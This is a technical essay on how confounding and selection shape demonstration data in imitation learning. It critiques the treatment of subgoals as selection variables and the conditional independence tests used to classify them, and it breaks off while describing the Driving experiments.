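# Selection and confounding in demonstration data: how the causal structure of recorded behaviour affects imitation learning

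## Imitation learning and the causal graphs behind recorded behaviour

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone or something performing a task. Engineers use it when they can observe good performance but cannot write down a score for it. For instance, competent driving is easy to film, but nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving. The system learns which actions went with which situations in the recordings and reproduces those patterns when it acts.

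The same regularity in recorded behaviour can have several causes. Suppose that drivers in a set of recordings brake more often when the gap to the car ahead is small. They may be reacting to the gap. Or the car ahead may be slowing, which shrinks the gap and also lights a brake lamp that the drivers react to. Or the drivers may ignore the gap, and whoever assembled the recordings may have discarded the trips in which a driver came close and didn't brake. The counts of gaps and braking can be identical in all three cases, but the cases call for different policies. Telling them apart is a problem of causal inference, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from statistics, epidemiology and econometrics.

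### Demonstrations, policies and behavioural cloning

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. The state describes the situation (for a car, its speed, lane and the gap ahead), and the action is what the demonstrator did in it. A transition is the step to the next state, s′, and its probability P(s′|s,a) depends on the environment. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), who argue in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* that subgoals are selection variables, use the standard setting, a Markov decision process. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action, and the learner never sees the reward that the demonstrator was working for.

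Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to learn a policy from demonstrations. It treats each recorded pair (s, a) as a training example, with the state as input and the action as the correct output, and fits the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over all pairs. With few states and plenty of data, the result is a table of frequencies, π(a|s) = P(a|s). If drivers braked in 90 of the 100 recorded moments when the gap was under ten metres, the clone brakes with probability 0.9 at such a gap, regardless of why the drivers braked.

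A clone can often do as well as the demonstrator without knowing all of the demonstrator's reasons for acting. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) proves that a clone matches the demonstrator's average performance under two conditions. The clone's inputs must include every recorded variable that directly influenced the demonstrator's action, and no unrecorded variable may influence both the action and the outcome. The running example is highway traffic filmed by drones. If a driver accelerates 90% of the time for private reasons unrelated to the road, a clone that accelerates at random 90% of the time does equally well on average.

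### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no variable may cause itself, even indirectly. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out a direct influence rather than allowing for it. Three variables connected in a row can form a chain (A → B → C), a fork (A ← B → C) or a collider (A → B ← C).

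In a chain, x → m → y, x influences y through m. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) describes a study in which postmenopausal oestrogens lower the risk of hip fracture, and investigators preferentially recruit women with hip fractures into the comparison group. Women who take oestrogens are therefore less likely to be recruited. Among women with hip fractures, however, oestrogen use does not help predict recruitment.

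In a fork, x ← c → y, one variable causes two others. Smoking makes people more likely to carry matches and more likely to get lung cancer, so carrying matches predicts lung cancer. The link disappears among smokers alone or among non-smokers alone.

Conditioning means examining a relation within fixed values of some other variable, such as by looking at smokers alone. An analyst can do this by putting the variable into a regression or by restricting the sample, and the glossary in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* counts both as conditioning. A dataset of recorded behaviour that contains only successful attempts is therefore already conditioned on success, even if nobody intended it.

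In a collider, x → g ← y, two variables cause a third, and conditioning on the third creates dependence between the first two instead of removing it. The simplest case is the set-up of the University of Toronto's *two coins* exercise, in which someone tosses two fair coins and ignores every pair with two tails. Before this filter, the second coin is heads with probability 1/2 whatever the first one shows. After it, three equally likely outcomes remain: heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads. If the first coin shows heads, the second is still heads with probability 1/2, but if the first shows tails, the second must be heads. The coins are now dependent, although neither influences the other and they have no common cause, because the filter fixes the value of their common effect, "at least one head".

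The same pattern appears in hospital records, where two diseases that are unrelated in the population can become associated among inpatients if each makes admission more likely. Hernán and colleagues credit this point to Joseph Berkson's 1946 work. In their own example, a gene variant and smoking are independent causes of heart disease. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, since something else has to account for their illness.

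### Reading independence off a graph

Larger graphs contain many chains, forks and colliders, and d-separation is the rule for combining them. To find out whether x and y should be independent once the analyst has conditioned on some set of variables Z:

1. List every path between x and y, following arrows in either direction and visiting no variable twice.
2. Go along each path and look at the variables in between. A variable in the middle of a chain or a fork blocks the path if it is in Z. A collider blocks the path unless the collider itself, or something it causes directly or indirectly, is in Z.
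3. One block is enough to close a path. If every path is closed, Z d-separates x and y.

In a graph with a common cause, x ← z → y, and an intermediate, x → w → y, both paths are open when no variable is held fixed. Conditioning on z closes the first path and conditioning on w closes the second, so the pair {z, w} d-separates x and y, but neither variable does so alone. It is easy to forget that conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path through that collider. If heart disease leads doctors to prescribe a diuretic, then restricting a study to people on the diuretic links the gene variant to smoking almost as surely as restricting it to heart patients, because the prescription carries information about the diagnosis.

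Two assumptions connect the graph to data. The Markov condition holds that every variable is independent of its non-descendants (the variables it does not cause, directly or indirectly) given its direct causes. It guarantees that variables that are d-separated in the graph are independent in the data. Faithfulness is the converse: the data contain no independences beyond those that the Markov condition entails. Inferring the graph from data requires both assumptions, because the Markov condition does not guarantee that variables that are not d-separated are dependent in the data. They are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph, but that may not be the distribution that produced the data.

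Faithfulness fails when influences cancel. A driving model from Bareinboim and colleagues shows this, although they use it to make a different point. The car in front slows half of the time, and the driver behind sees its tail light and accelerates exactly when it is not slowing. The distance between the cars is right exactly when either the front car slows or the driver behind accelerates, but not both, so with this driver it is always right. A quantity that never varies is independent of everything, so the recordings contain no association between accelerating and distance, even though accelerating directly affects distance. Skilled demonstrators probably produce near-cancellations of this kind quite often, because cancelling out disturbances is a large part of skill.

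### Interventions, and why recordings contain none

An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. In the graph, it deletes the arrows into that variable, replaces them with a new rule, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Giving matches to a random group of people doesn't change their cancer risk, because the intervention deletes the arrow from smoking to matches, which was part of the only path between matches and cancer.

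Deploying a learned policy is an intervention too. It removes whatever rule the demonstrator was following and installs π. In the recordings the demonstrator's rule was in force throughout, and the learner set nothing. Recordings are therefore observations of actions, even though the demonstrator was acting the whole time. (An experimenter could change this by making demonstrators act on random instructions, but ordinary demonstration data do not come about that way.)

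In the tail-light model, drone footage does not show the tail light, so the clone can only copy how often the driver accelerates, which is half of the time. It accelerates at random, gets the distance right half of the time, and earns half of the driver's reward. On a second highway, where the distance is correct whatever the driver does, the footage would be identical, with accelerations in half of the recordings and a correct distance in all of them, but the random clone would perform perfectly.

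Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this for sequential decision problems that may have hidden influences. Any such environment has a counterpart with the same recorded transition probabilities and average rewards but different responses to intervention. A learner cannot tell the two apart from more recordings of the same kind, so it needs either an experiment or an assumption about the graph.

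### One table from three graphs

The braking example from the start can be made exact. Suppose the recordings contain these proportions:

| | Driver brakes | Driver does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large gap | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Drivers in this dataset always brake when the gap is small and brake half the time when it is large. A clone trained on the gap alone will do the same.

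A causal chain from the gap to the driver's perception to braking can generate the table. The gap is small a third of the time, and the driver always brakes when it looks small and otherwise brakes at random. In this case, the clone reproduces the driver's behaviour faithfully.

A fork, in which the slowing of the car ahead affects both the gap and the driver's braking, can also produce these frequencies. Suppose the car ahead is slowing two thirds of the time. Whenever it slows, the driver sees its brake lamp and brakes, and by then the gap is small in half of the cases. When it is not slowing, the gap is large and the driver does not brake. Braking at a small gap, braking at a large gap and not braking at a large gap then each occur a third of the time, as before. But this driver brakes at a large gap exactly when the car ahead is slowing, not at random. The clone brakes at random half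 of the time when the gap is large, so it misses half of the moments when the car ahead has begun to slow but the gap is still large. To brake at the right moments, it needs a camera that can see the lamp.

The collider version repeats the two-coin example, with a large gap as heads on the first coin and braking as heads on the second. Drivers brake half of the time regardless of the gap, and an editor deletes every recording with a small gap and no braking. A clone trained on the remaining recordings is more careful than any of the drivers. This is desirable as long as the clone should meet the editor's standard. But the link between gap and braking has no basis in how the drivers behaved, which matters if the task changes to one where a small gap is fine, such as joining a convoy.

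No statistical test on these two columns alone could distinguish the three graphs, because the columns are the same under all three. A test would also need a recording of the third variable or of several moments in sequence.

### Confounding bias and selection bias

Epidemiologists encountered forks and colliders long before researchers trained models to imitate drivers, usually when asking whether an exposure causes a disease. Hernán and colleagues proposed definitions based on the causal graph. Confounding is the bias that arises when exposure and outcome share a common cause. Selection bias arises from conditioning on a common effect of the exposure (or a cause of it) and the outcome (or a cause of it). They show that volunteer bias, loss of patients during follow-up, missing answers and badly chosen comparison groups all have this second structure. The same definitions apply to recorded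 behaviour, with state and action in place of exposure and outcome.

Econometrics arrived at selection from another direction. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper whose final version *Econometrica* published in 1979, treats it as a problem of missing data on the outcome. Let a wage be Y₁ = X₁β₁ + U₁, where X₁ holds measured characteristics and U₁ everything unmeasured. The analyst sees the wage only if a second quantity, X₂β₂ + U₂, is above zero, which might stand for a woman's decision to take a job. The average wage in the available data is then

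E(Y₁ | X₁, X₂, wage seen) = X₁β₁ + E(U₁ | U₂ > −X₂β₂).

An ordinary regression leaves out the last term. If U₁ and U₂ are unrelated, the term is zero and omitting it causes no bias. If they are related, variables that affect only the decision to work, such as the number of children in Heckman's example, can appear to affect wages. In the causal graph, working is a collider because children and unmeasured traits both influence it. The traits also influence the wage, and the collider's value is fixed because the sample contains only women who work.

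The two traditions define selection bias somewhat differently. Heckman finds that when the chance of inclusion does not depend on measured characteristics, the slopes are correct and only the intercept is wrong. He still counts this as selection bias, whereas the definition from epidemiology requires a link between selection and the exposure. Similarly, an editor who drops clips of hard braking regardless of the gap makes braking rarer in demonstration data, but cannot create a link between braking and gap where there was none.

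Heckman also distinguishes two sources of selection. People may select themselves, as when someone joins a union because the non-union alternative was worse, or the analyst may select the sample, for example by keeping only families that stayed together throughout a survey. He holds that both distort the estimates in the same way. Similarly, in demonstrations, the actor picks actions because they lead to a goal, and the collector keeps some recordings and drops others.

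Economists also use the word "selection" for forks. If an analyst has wages for both union and non-union workers, nobody is missing from the sample. But some unmeasured trait may influence both union membership and wages, which is confounding by the graph definition. Lindsey and Millimet use this case in *Treatment endogeneity versus sample selection bias* to distinguish two terms that they find people using interchangeably.

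Sometimes the same adjustment works for both selection bias and confounding. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a study of exercise and heart disease restricted to firefighters. People who like physical activity are more likely to exercise and to become firefighters. Parental income also affects whether people become firefighters and, through childhood diet, their risk of heart disease. Being a firefighter is therefore a collider, and restricting the study to firefighters creates bias. The investigators can remove this bias by comparing people with similar parental income, as they would for a confounder.

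In other studies, confounding and selection bias have different remedies. An analyst can remove confounding by conditioning on the common cause. Selection bias comes from conditioning on a common effect, which an analyst who has only the selected sample cannot undo. Analysts usually correct for it by reweighting the cases that remain. If three of four similar patients drop out of a study, the one who stays is counted four times. Reweighting requires that every kind of case had some chance of staying in the sample. In the braking example, the editor deleted every recording with a small gap and no braking, so none remain to be reweighted.

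## Three hidden structures, and whether a goal is a cause or an effect

In the braking example, an editor had deleted recordings, and anyone who knew the editor's rule could work out its effect on the data. Qiu and colleagues use the same graph for unedited demonstrations. They hold that the demonstrator's subgoal, a variable marking which part of the task is under way, is a common effect of state and action. Recordings of purposeful behaviour would then be selected data even without any editing. Whether they are right depends on whether the goal causes the action or the action causes the goal.

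### Three graphs over time

Qiu and colleagues compare three graphs, which all contain the environment's transition rule, sₜ → sₜ₊₁ ← aₜ. The arrows mean that the state s and action a at time step t influence the next state. This rule is the same for every task. Each graph also has a hidden variable at each time step, which influences the one at the next step. The graphs differ in how the hidden variable connects to the state and the action.

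| Hidden variable | Within a step | Between steps | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder c | sₜ ← cₜ → aₜ | cₜ → cₜ₊₁ | The car ahead is slowing |
| Selection variable g | sₜ → gₜ ← aₜ | gₜ → gₜ₊₁ | The clip meets the editor's standard |
| Intermediate m | sₜ → mₜ → aₜ | mₜ → mₜ₊₁ | The driver perceives a small gap |

A confounder can affect the next state without going through the action, along cₜ → cₜ₊₁ → sₜ₊₁. An intermediate can affect the next state only by changing what the demonstrator does. When the subgoal gₜ is a selection variable, its only outgoing arrow in this graph leads to gₜ₊₁, so it doesn't influence any state or action, only which states and actions appear in the data.

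None of the three graphs has a direct arrow from state to action, and leaving it out is a strong assumption. In the confounder graph, demonstrators react to something that also affects the current state, rather than to the state itself. In the selection graph, no arrow points to the action, so before selection demonstrators act without regard to their situation. A driver who looks at the road and steers accordingly fits only the intermediate graph, and only if the driver's perception counts as m.

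Qiu and colleagues defend leaving out the direct arrow from states to actions. They argue that a policy π(a|s) describes an inference from states to actions, not a direct causal relation, and that the dependence between the two comes from the subgoal. An appendix lets confounders, selection variables and intermediates operate together, but its main result and their independence tests still require the direct arrow to be absent.

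### The picnic, the cinema and the weather

The paper's main illustration is a person at home who might go on a picnic or to the cinema. For a picnic, the person goes to the shops and then drives to the park; for the cinema, the person checks the listings online and then buys tickets. If somebody intervenes and makes the person buy cinema tickets, the day ends at the cinema, so the actions determine which subgoal comes about. No action changes the weather, though the weather affects what the person does and how the day unfolds. The paper's causal diagram therefore shows the weather as a confounder and the subgoal as a selection variable.

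Their second argument is about physics. If a subgoal were a confounder, it would have an arrow into the state, so switching from a picnic to the cinema would change a person's surroundings by some means other than their actions. That is unrealistic, since losing interest in going to the park doesn't change the length of the road there.

This is a good argument against treating goals as confounders in the paper's sense, but it rules out only an arrow from the goal to the state. It does not apply to a fourth graph, g → a ← s, in which the goal and the state both cause the action directly. In this goal-as-cause structure, the picnicker's plan affects what the picnicker does but not the road. Most people would probably draw this graph if asked.

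### Planning as inference

The formal case for drawing a goal as an effect comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act to collect reward. Planning as inference, also called control as inference, treats choosing an action as inferring what the agent probably did, supposing that things went well.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard version, which unifies earlier work under names such as Kalman duality and KL-divergence control. He starts with the usual states, actions and transitions, and adds a binary variable Oₜ at each step, which is 1 if the step is "optimal". State and action both point into it, with

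p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)),

where r is the reward. (For this to be a probability, rewards must be zero or negative. A reward of 0 makes the step optimal for certain, and a reward of −2 gives it a chance of about 0.14.) The planner then conditions on Oₜ = 1 at every step and reads off the actions. In a world without chance, each feasible course of action gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a plan with total reward −1 is about seven times as probable as a plan with total reward −3.

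Qiu and colleagues compare their graph with this one in an appendix, where the subgoal takes the place of Oₜ. The two graphs closely match. In both, state and action cause a variable that is held fixed at "success", and no arrow points into the action.

The resulting policy follows from Bayes' rule in three lines. Let π0(a|s) be the base behaviour, meaning the distribution of actions before any goal or filter applies. Let p(g|s,a) be the probability that the goal comes about if the agent takes action a in state s. The probability that the agent takes a and the goal comes about can be written in two ways:

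p(a, g | s) = π0(a|s) · p(g|s,a)

p(a, g | s) = p(g|s) · π(a|s,g)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by p(g|s) gives

π(a|s,g) = π0(a|s) · p(g|s,a) / p(g|s).

The denominator is the same for every action, so π(a|s,g) ∝ π0(a|s) p(g|s,a). The goal-conditioned policy is the base behaviour with each action weighted by how likely it is to lead to the goal.

Some invented numbers for the picnicker's first action of the day show the formula at work:

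| First action | Base behaviour | Chance of a picnic afterwards | Product | Policy given a picnic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shops | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.80 |
| Look up films | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Lie on the sofa | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.15, the share of all days that end in a picnic, and dividing each product by 0.15 gives the last column. An action that never occurs in the base behaviour keeps a probability of zero, however well it would serve the goal. If every action were equally likely to lead to a picnic, conditioning on a picnic would leave the probabilities unchanged.

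The last column also has something odd in it. A person who is set on a picnic would presumably go to the shops every time, but this policy lies on the sofa one day in ten. That is because Bayes' rule describes what base behaviour looks like on the days that happen to end in a picnic. It doesn't describe what someone does who has decided to have one. Levine closes this gap through the size of the rewards: as they grow, the policy comes closer to always picking the best action. (Conditioning on success has a further problem when luck helps decide the outcome, because it makes gambles look wise.)

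Levine's derivation assumes that the base behaviour is uniform over actions. He notes that his graph has no factor for the base behaviour, and that a non-uniform one can be included in the reward instead. Similarly, nothing causes the action in the selection graph of Qiu and colleagues, so π0(a|s) reduces to π0(a), and any tendency to act differently in different situations has to come from p(g|s,a).

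For goals many steps away, Levine works backwards from the final step, computing the probability that all the remaining steps are optimal for each state and action. The calculation omits earlier steps because, once the current state is known, their success provides no further information about the current action.

Planning as inference works well for computing policies. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the main advantage is that a learner can use data collected under a different policy without the usual noisy corrections, and it traces several algorithms to planning as inference, including soft actor-critic. But none of this depends on the direction of the arrow between action and success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a variant with no such arrow, which replaces the optimality variable with an undirected potential, a weight exp(r/τ) on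 each pair of state and action, where τ sets how sharply the weight falls as the reward drops.

Levine's model defines a task by its reward function r, which is not a node in the graph. Someone has to fix r before there is any success to condition on, and a different r gives a different policy. So Oₜ, which is an effect of the action, represents success, while the agent's purpose is in r, which determines the action.

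### The case for the goal as a cause

The rival view is based on the order of events. Suppose someone decides at breakfast to have a picnic, fills a basket at ten and reaches the park at noon. The decision could have caused the packing, but the arrival couldn't, because it happened afterwards.

Interventions also support treating the goal as a cause. If a passenger gives the driver a new destination, the driver takes different turns. Hernán and colleagues define an exposure as having a causal effect on an individual's outcome if that outcome would have been different under a different exposure. By that definition, the instruction is a cause of the turn.

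The cinema ticket example leads to the same conclusion when applied to the person's intention. Someone who wants a picnic but is made to buy cinema tickets still wants a picnic. Forcing the action changes neither the intention nor the weather, so by the paper's own test an intention counts as a cause. It differs from the weather only in having no direct effect on the surroundings.

I think most of the disagreement comes from using the word "goal" for two variables, the goal the demonstrator intends and the goal the demonstrator achieves. The intended goal causes the actions, and the actions cause the achieved goal. The argument from the cinema tickets is correct about achieved goals, and the argument from instructions is correct about intended ones. If every demonstration in a dataset succeeds, the two variables always have the same value, so we can't tell from the recordings which one a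 label refers to. They differ when a demonstration fails. If the picnickers find the park closed, the shopping and the drive look the same as on any other picnic day, but there is no achieved picnic to explain them.

Qiu and colleagues themselves often describe the subgoal as a cause. They write that subgoals "guide policy" and that the current subgoal affects the current action. In their crossroads example, whether the agent turns left or right depends on its choice of subgoal, because the state alone does not determine the turn. To make synthetic sequences of colours, their program first picks a subgoal, which is the colour to move to, and then computes the action as the difference between the current state and that subgoal. The subgoal is therefore a cause of the action in these data, yet the independence tests classed the data as selection. Their trained policy also picks a subgoal that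 suits the current state before acting on it.

In the graph g → a ← s, the action is the collider. If drivers leave a motorway either because they live in the next town or because they are short of fuel, a driver who turns off with a full tank probably lives there. People infer each other's intentions this way all the time, reasoning from actions back to goals even though goals cause actions.

Over several steps, the goal-as-cause structure also starts to resemble confounding. Someone planning a picnic goes to a grocer's and reaches for the bread there, both because of the plan. The plan caused the earlier action that led to the current state, and it also causes the current action. If nobody recorded the plan, it is a hidden common cause of the current state and the current action, although it has no arrow into any state.

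### One distribution, read in two directions

Defenders of the selection graph can reply that a probability distribution has no built-in direction. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a selection model of reasoning in language models, take this position about their own graph. They draw the arrows from the lower-level variables up to the higher-level ones, because that is the direction in which they identify the hidden structure from data. When the model generates a piece of reasoning, it samples from the top down. The two directions are compatible because of the identity behind Bayes' rule:

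p(g|s) · π(a|s,g) = π0(a|s) · p(g|s,a).

On the left, we draw a goal and then an action that suits it, while on the right we draw an action and then work out which goal it serves.

Two taxi firms illustrate this. At the first, a dispatcher gives half the drivers a slip marked "left" and the other half a slip marked "right", and they turn accordingly at the crossroads. At the second, half the drivers choose to turn left and half choose to turn right, and a clerk files each trip under the turn taken. The two archives are identical, and a clone trained on either turns left when its input is "left".

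Interventions would still have different effects at the two firms, because the goal is a cause of the turn at the first and an effect of it at the second. Changing a slip at the first firm before the driver sets out changes the turn, but relabelling a file at the second does not. Grabbing the steering wheel changes the label at the second firm but not the slip at the first.

Accepting this reply therefore means giving up the causal reading of the graph. If the arrows from action to goal only show the direction in which an analyst reads the data, the graph can still be useful for inference, but it does not predict what a demonstrator would do under a new instruction.

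The concession matters little if the aim is just to copy behaviour with recorded goals, since π(a|s,g) is the same in both readings. It matters more for Qiu and colleagues' criticism of other methods. They object that earlier work on finding subtasks ignored how the data were generated, and warn that a structure that conflicts with the true generating process can lead to the wrong subtasks. That objection requires the arrows to describe the generating process, not just a way of reading the result.

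Reversing the arrows can also require adding another one. Suppose the dispatcher now writes "north" on 80% of the slips and "south" on the rest. Cars from the east turn right to go north, and cars from the west turn left. Across all trips, 80% of cars from the east turn right but only 20% of cars from the west do, so the turn depends on where the car came from even without looking at the slips. If we treat the goal as an effect of the action, the base behaviour π0(a|s) must therefore vary with the state. This requires an arrow from state to action, which the selection graph leaves out. With equal numbers of north and south slips, the dependence would cancel out and the arrow would seem unnecessary.

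This firm's archive was not selected from a larger one. A defender could avoid the extra arrow by supposing that it was, and that cars turned at random but a clerk threw away most of the southbound trips. The numbers can be made to fit this assumption even though it is false.

### Selection by the actor and selection by the collector

Introducing the imaginary clerk is the disputed step in the argument. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper with some of the same authors, defines a selection variable as one that depends on the observed variables and has a criterion that every observed data point has met. The data therefore follow the conditional distribution P(X|S), not P(X). The paper applies this definition to two kinds of case.

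One of their cases is a set of stock-market records from which someone has removed all but the busiest days. This is selection by the collector, in the classical sense. Heckman (1990), in *Selection Bias and Self-selection*, describes the problem as the distorted picture of a population that results when some rule other than simple random sampling determines who or what enters the sample. Here the population is all trading days. The quiet days also happened, and anyone with the full records can look them up.

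Another case is selection by the actor, as when a composer with an artistic aim chooses certain musical patterns over others. The sample is the finished piece, but the population is hard to identify. It would have to consist of the patterns the composer considered and rejected, or of the music the composer would have written with no aim at all. For a driver on the way to the park, it would consist of turns the driver never took.

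The two kinds of selection imply different things about how the demonstrator responds to a change. Suppose an experimenter narrows the gap to the car ahead. If gap and braking are linked because an editor filtered the clips, the driver brakes no more often, and the change only affects whether the editor keeps the clip. If the driver brakes to avoid a crash, the driver brakes more. The selection graph has no arrow into the action, so it predicts no change in braking, which is correct only in the editor's case.

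Fields differ on whether the actor's case counts as selection bias. Economists have long counted people's own decisions as a source of selection, and *Sample Selection Bias*, a chapter in a companion to econometrics, treats them as a more important source than the way surveyors collect data. Epidemiologists define the term more narrowly. When doctors give a drug mainly to the patients who seem to need it, their reasons influence the treatment and also predict the outcome. Hernán and colleagues note that epidemiologists call this "confounding by indication", while statisticians and econometricians may call it "selection bias". Under Hernán and colleagues' own definitions it is confounding, because the reason for the treatment is a common cause. The course text *Selection bias* distinguishes confounding, as a state of nature, from selection bias, as an artefact of the research process. By that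 distinction a demonstrator's goal is a source of confounding, because it exists whether or not anyone is doing research.

Selection can be classical even when the demonstrators do it themselves. Hernán and colleagues count volunteer bias as selection bias, and volunteers decide for themselves whether to be in a study. If only confident drivers agree to carry a camera, the drivers' own choices have filtered the dataset in the classical sense, because the nervous drivers and their trips exist but are missing from it. A decision about how to drive is different because it produces the trip, rather than determining whether an existing trip is included.

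Some cases fall in between. A composer who writes down twenty openings and discards nineteen is acting as a collector, and so is a robot operator who repeats a movement until it works and saves only the last attempt. The rejected attempts happened, and a camera left running would have recorded them. A composer who tries out the openings mentally also rejects some, but judges only imagined results, and that judgement comes before the notes on the page and helps cause them. This is probably the best case for describing goals in terms of "selection", but even here the goal causes the recorded action.

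Zheng and colleagues give an example where the two kinds are hard to separate. A shopper buys a painting, eats a steak, buys a watch and then buys salad. The shopper's wealth is a confounder because it explains both the painting and the watch, and eating the steak directly causes the salad purchase. The record is in the dataset because researchers were studying people with a healthy lifestyle, to which a balanced diet contributes, so the lifestyle is a selection variable. But the shopper also bought the salad to eat a balanced diet. The researchers applied their criterion after the shopping was over, while the shopper's aim influenced the shopping itself, yet the example represents both with a single node.

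When the collector does the selecting, π0 is a real distribution. An engineer can ask the collector for the rule, recover some of the discarded recordings, and compare behaviour before and after the filter. There are no such data for π0 if the actor does the selecting. One option is then to define π0 as the average of what demonstrators do across all their goals, π0(a|s) = Σ p(g|s) π(a|s,g). Bayes' rule holds automatically for any demonstrator under this definition, so it can't be evidence that goals are selection variables. The other option is to take π0 as what demonstrators would do if they had no goal. This is a substantive claim, but it can't be tested with ordinary demonstrations.

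### Goals within goals

People usually pursue several goals at once, some as parts of others. Qiu and colleagues use the example of travelling to New York, which consists of walking out of the house, getting into the car, driving, and catching a plane. Walking out of the house itself consists of standing up, picking up the luggage, and walking to the door. The journey may also be part of a business trip that includes attending a meeting and giving a presentation.

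They extend the selection graph upwards to cover this. Each subgoal has an arrow to the larger goal it serves. For example, walking to the door contributes to reaching New York, which contributes to the business trip. As with the picnic, the arrows mean that achieving the smaller goals brings about the larger one. Every larger goal is then a collider for the goals below it, and holding it fixed makes them dependent on each other.

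This can explain why subgoals fit together even if none of them influences the next. Suppose a traveller sometimes leaves home late and sometimes takes the toll road, and that the two are generally unrelated. Among journeys on which the traveller caught the plane, late departures will go with the toll road more often, because a late departure on the slow road usually means a missed flight. The main version of the graph connects successive subgoals with direct arrows, but the appendix shows that a shared higher goal can replace them.

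The goal-as-cause view reverses these arrows. The meeting in New York is the reason for catching the plane, and catching the plane is the reason for leaving the house. A larger goal is then a common cause of the smaller ones, so they should be independent once it is held fixed, unless something else connects them. In the example, a traveller who notices the late start chooses the toll road because of it, so the goal-as-cause graph needs an additional arrow from the departure to the choice of road.

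Kong and colleagues say they prefer the language of selection because a purely top-down account often needs many links among variables on the same level to keep the parts consistent. In the selection reading, a higher-level variable takes a given value because the parts below it already form a consistent whole. This reading has the advantage of needing fewer links, which may make the hidden structure easier to recover from data. For the traveller, however, the additional arrow is worth keeping because it describes something that happened when the traveller looked at the clock and changed route.

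Recordings that stop early are a harder problem for the achievement reading. Suppose a camera films the traveller picking up the luggage and walking to the door, but its battery runs out in the driveway. The recording is in the dataset whether or not the traveller reached New York, so nobody selected it for the arrival. But the traveller's intention to go there still explains why they picked up the luggage.

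## Testing for selection when the goal is recorded

Qiu and colleagues also argue that if a dataset records the subgoal at every step along with the state and the action, the dependences among the three show whether the subgoal is a confounder, an intermediate or a selection variable. They look for these dependences with conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables still carry information about each other once others are held fixed. Each test returns a p-value, the probability of finding a link at least this strong if the variables were really independent. A p-value near zero is evidence of dependence, but a large one means only that the test found none, possibly because there are few data or the test is weak.

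### The three tests, path by path

Let dₜ be the recorded variable whose role is in question. If it is a selection variable, three things should hold:

- Within-step test: sₜ and aₜ are dependent given dₜ.
- Carry-over test: dₜ and aₜ₊₁ are dependent given dₜ₊₁.
- Next-state test: sₜ₊₁ and dₜ are independent given sₜ and aₜ.

In the within-step test, the selection graph has the path sₜ → gₜ ← aₜ. The subgoal is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed makes state and action dependent. In the confounder graph, holding cₜ fixed blocks the path sₜ ← cₜ → aₜ. Every other path between state and action is also blocked. A path that enters the action through a cause must go through cₜ, the action's only cause, and a path that leaves the action through an effect meets a collider that the test does not hold fixed, such as sₜ₊₁. In the intermediate graph, holding mₜ fixed blocks every path for the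 same reason, because mₜ is the action's only cause there.

The carry-over test uses the arrow between successive hidden variables. With a selection variable, the path gₜ → gₜ₊₁ ← aₜ₊₁ has a collider in the middle, and holding gₜ₊₁ fixed opens it. With a confounder the path is cₜ → cₜ₊₁ → aₜ₊₁, a chain that the same step closes, and with an intermediate it is the chain mₜ → mₜ₊₁ → aₜ₊₁. (In its running text the paper at one point conditions on gₜ instead of gₜ₊₁, which would make the test meaningless. The proposition and the tables have gₜ₊₁.)

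In the next-state test, three short routes connect a selection variable to the next state. Holding the state fixed closes gₜ ← sₜ → sₜ₊₁, and holding the action fixed closes gₜ ← aₜ → sₜ₊₁. The third route, gₜ → gₜ₊₁ ← sₜ₊₁, is also closed because the collider gₜ₊₁ is not held fixed. A confounder, unlike an intermediate, has a route to the next state that avoids both the current state and the action, cₜ → cₜ₊₁ → sₜ₊₁, so the test should show dependence for a confounder.

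| | Within-step | Carry-over | Next-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection variable | dependent | dependent | independent |
| Confounder | independent | independent | dependent |
| Intermediate | independent | independent | independent |

### What Propositions 1 to 3 establish

Under Proposition 1, dₜ is a selection variable if the within-step test shows dependence between state and action. The proposition assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, and that dₜ is exactly one of the three kinds of variable and the same kind at every step. The proof rules out the other two kinds, confounder and intermediate, because either would make state and action independent in the test.

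According to Proposition 2, dₜ is a selection variable if and only if the within-step and carry-over tests both find dependence. According to Proposition 3, the next-state test must find independence if dₜ is a selection variable. The same is true if dₜ is an intermediate, so independence in that test cannot establish selection on its own.

The carry-over test adds less than Proposition 2 suggests. Given faithfulness, a selection variable always produces dependence in the within-step test, and the other two kinds of variable never do. The within-step test is therefore enough to distinguish the three graphs, and the carry-over test is a second check on the same conclusion.

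The proof of Proposition 1 works by elimination, so it requires a complete list of candidate graphs, but its list omits every graph with a direct arrow from state to action. If we add that arrow to the confounder graph, state and action are dependent whatever else we hold fixed, and applying Proposition 1 would misclassify the confounder as a selection variable.

### The Driving and Color data

Qiu and colleagues ran the tests on two kinds of data. In Driving, a simulated car starts at the left end of a map, facing up or down, and drives to the right end along either a yellow or a blue path. The state is the car's position and heading (x, y, θ), and the action is its rate of turn. There are 100 trajectories, 50 for each path. The single-step version of the tests runs a separate test across trajectories at each time step and averages the p-values over time. The multi-step version pools the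 time steps, draws subsets of the data, and averages the results over the subsets.

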